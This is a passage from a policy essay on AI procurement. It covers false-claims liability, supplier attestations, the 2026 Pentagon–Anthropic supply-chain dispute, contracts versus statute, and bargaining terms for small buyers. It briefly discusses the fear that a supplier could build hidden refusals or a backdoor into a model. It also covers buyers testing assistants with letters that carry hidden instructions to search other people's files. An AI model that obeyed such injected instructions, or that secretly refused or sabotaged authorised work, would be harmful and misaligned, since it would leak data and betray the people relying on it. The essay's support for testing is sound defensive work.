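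Triple damages help because investigators catch only some offenders. Suppose a company can save $300,000 by ignoring its security terms, and the government would lose $1 million as a result. With ordinary damages, cheating pays whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30 per cent. Triple damages lower that threshold to 10 per cent, even without counting the penalties for each claim. But if the chance of getting caught is only 2 per cent, triple damages won't deter a company that thinks purely about money, so the law depends on whistleblowers to raise that chance.

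The Act punishes dishonesty, so a contractor that did its best and still suffered a break-in faces little risk under it. The falsehood also has to be material, meaning important enough to affect the government's decision to pay. Baker Botts cites a case in which a court found a breach immaterial because the government knew about it and kept buying. An agency may therefore weaken its own case if it learns that its integrator has stopped keeping logs but keeps paying the invoices without objecting. It should object in writing even if it has to keep using the assistant.

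The Act is a poor fit for the 200-person firm because the firm would be the defendant, as the contract holder, even though its provider controlled the technology. Baker Botts warns that every invoice the firm sent while the provider wasn't complying could count as a separate false claim, and that an employee who knew could sue. Larger penalties can't make the firm's certificate more accurate if the firm has no way to check what the developer does.

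Buyers can get more honest answers by changing the form to let suppliers write "we asked the developer and it refused to say". That answer is truthful, so it doesn't expose the supplier to a charge of fraud, and the buyer learns what it needs to investigate itself.

| Method | What it tells the buyer | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | What the supplier is willing to put in writing | Simple facts within the supplier's control, such as who has an account |
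| Third-party certification | What an assessor found on one occasion | Premises and networks that the buyer can't visit |
| Legal liability for false statements | Nothing in advance, though it makes the other answers more reliable | Lies that an insider is likely to notice |

A test the buyer can run itself is better than any of the three methods. The housing ministry doesn't need an attestation that letters can't trigger searches of other people's files, because its testers can send such letters and check what happens. It needs the three methods mainly for the developer's premises and copies of data that it can't see.

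### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic refused a contract term on how the Pentagon could use its Claude models, and the government's response went far beyond ending the contract. According to the court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February.

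On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued in California and in Washington.

The Pentagon wanted the law, not a supplier's policy, to set the limits on military use. It also feared that a company that strongly objected to some of the department's work might act on those objections. The appeals court in Washington accepted this argument on 25 September by two votes to one, with Judge Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised tasks (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

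Anthropic says it was punished for refusing to drop two restrictions. In August, a federal judge in California agreed that the department's parallel designation, under a different law, was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). The judge also found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security.

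On 13 October the company asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a small number to predict from. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

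The Pentagon treated its supplier as what a threat-based access assessment would call an adversary able to alter the weights. The government had already conceded that it had no evidence Anthropic could push an update without the government's consent. That concession addresses the fear of remote interference, but not the fear that the company might build a refusal into a version the department then accepted. Testing each version before accepting it would reduce this second risk but not remove it, because tests can miss a backdoor. The risk deserves more weight if a company that openly refuses a use is also more likely to sabotage it secretly. The two courts took very different views of the danger.

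Other suppliers will have noticed the size of the penalty, and some will accept terms they would once have negotiated. Others may decide that the military is too risky a customer, or make the buyer less safe by keeping quiet about the limits of their products. GSA's March draft would have made the same demand of every AI supplier on its contracts. It gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred models from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies. The June draft narrowed the licence, which PSC, the contractors' trade group, welcomed.

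### Contracts in place of law

Critics of regulation by contract can point to most of the problems above. A contract protects one buyer, so if the ministry persuades the developer to warn it about new weaknesses, the developer may still not warn another customer, such as a hospital. An official can waive a term when a project is late. People harmed by a failure, such as tenants whose addresses leak, usually have no say in the terms and no right to enforce them. A statute could require every developer to report serious weaknesses to all its customers, and a regulator could inspect developers that refuse inspections by individual buyers.

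Contracts can also settle policy questions without a public decision. Legislators should decide how far the military may use AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons, but in 2026 the Pentagon and a company tried to settle part of that question in a negotiation with a three-day deadline. Baker Botts argues that by requiring contract terms that conflict with state laws against discrimination by AI, GSA could have pushed companies to abandon their compliance programmes without persuading a court that federal law overrode those laws.

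GSA's authority to impose such terms has legal limits. Palantir told GSA that the agency had no independent authority to make a governmentwide rule. Baker Botts noted that the March draft's boldest terms rested on a general power to make purchasing economical and efficient, and that courts have become sceptical of agencies that use broad powers for major policies. A court could strike out a term that agencies had come to rely on.

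The usual reply is that contracts are faster than legislation. GSA published its first draft on 6 March 2026, and the final clause took effect on 19 October, a little over seven months later. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, when many of its duties did not yet apply. A buyer that signs next month can't wait for a statute, and a contract can cover details that no legislature will consider, such as which letters an assistant may search for.

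The speed has drawbacks and isn't guaranteed. GSA initially allowed 14 days for comments on a draft that turned out to need major changes, and Baker Botts argued that the law required 60. CMMC, also a purchasing scheme, has taken longer than the AI Act did. Contract terms tend to take longer to introduce when suppliers must prove compliance rather than just promise it.

Contracts suit duties specific to one system, such as a limit on database searches or a right to roll back an update. Duties that a developer owes to all its customers, such as warning them about a weakness that attackers are exploiting, should be set by law. Until such a law exists, each buyer has to negotiate for these duties separately, and those with the least bargaining power are the least likely to get them.

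### What drives suppliers away

Any demand carries the risk that the supplier will sell to someone else. Bowne studied this risk for the Pentagon by surveying decision-makers at AI firms and then interviewing some of them about the reasons for their answers. In his thesis, finished in February 2023 and released more widely in 2025, he concludes that AI firms see the Pentagon as an attractive customer, but that its contract law and buying procedures are among the biggest obstacles to working with it. Firms preferred negotiable contracts that were awarded quickly and left room to change the product as work went on. They were put off by fixed requirements and by rules unknown in the commercial market.

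This suggests that a supplier may object more to how a buyer imposes a security test than to the test itself. A bidder that can discuss how testers will access the model, and what happens if they find something, may accept a term it would have refused in a standard form. This also supports the Pentagon's use of OTAs, which Bowne recommends.

Firms told Bowne which terms they preferred, but they might sign others if enough money were at stake. He also did his research before language models became a large business and before the Pentagon blacklisted an American AI company, so firms may now see the department differently.

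### A buyer with little leverage

A town council that spends £20,000 a year on an assistant can't make a large developer rewrite its terms. Zava suggests that private buyers borrow the structure of the GSA clause without assuming they have GSA's bargaining power. He would prioritize terms that "connect a promised right to something the buyer can actually test". For example, permission to send the assistant 300 letters with hidden instructions gives the council a test it can run, which a promise of "industry-leading security" does not.

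The council will do best with requests that cost the supplier little.

- **Settings that already exist.** Many developers sell business versions with shorter storage of prompts and a choice of model version. The council can require the integrator to use these and to show it the settings.
- **Facts about the chain.** The integrator can name the developer, the host and the model, provide a copy of the terms it clicked on, and forward any notice that the model is about to change.
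- **Permission to test its own copy.** The council needs access to its own configuration and to invented data, not to the developer's secrets.
- **An easy way out.** The council can ask to leave without penalty, and to take its data, if the supplier changes its terms or fails the test.
- **Payment after proof.** It can pay monthly, or hold back a tenth of the price until the assistant passes.

The last two matter most because the council can use them without suing anyone. A right to damages is little use to a buyer that can't afford a lawyer, but a supplier that wants the remaining £2,000 has a reason to fix the leak. The council should ask for these terms while the bidders are still competing.

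Small buyers can also join together. Twenty councils that use the same template and share one set of testers are worth £400,000 a year to a supplier, which is enough for its legal department to talk to them. Each council still has to test its own setup, but they can negotiate the developer's duties once, as a group.

If the supplier still refuses, the council can limit what it gives the assistant, regardless of what the developer's terms allow. It can remove names before sending a letter to the model, keep the database disconnected, or use the assistant only for letters about bins and parking.
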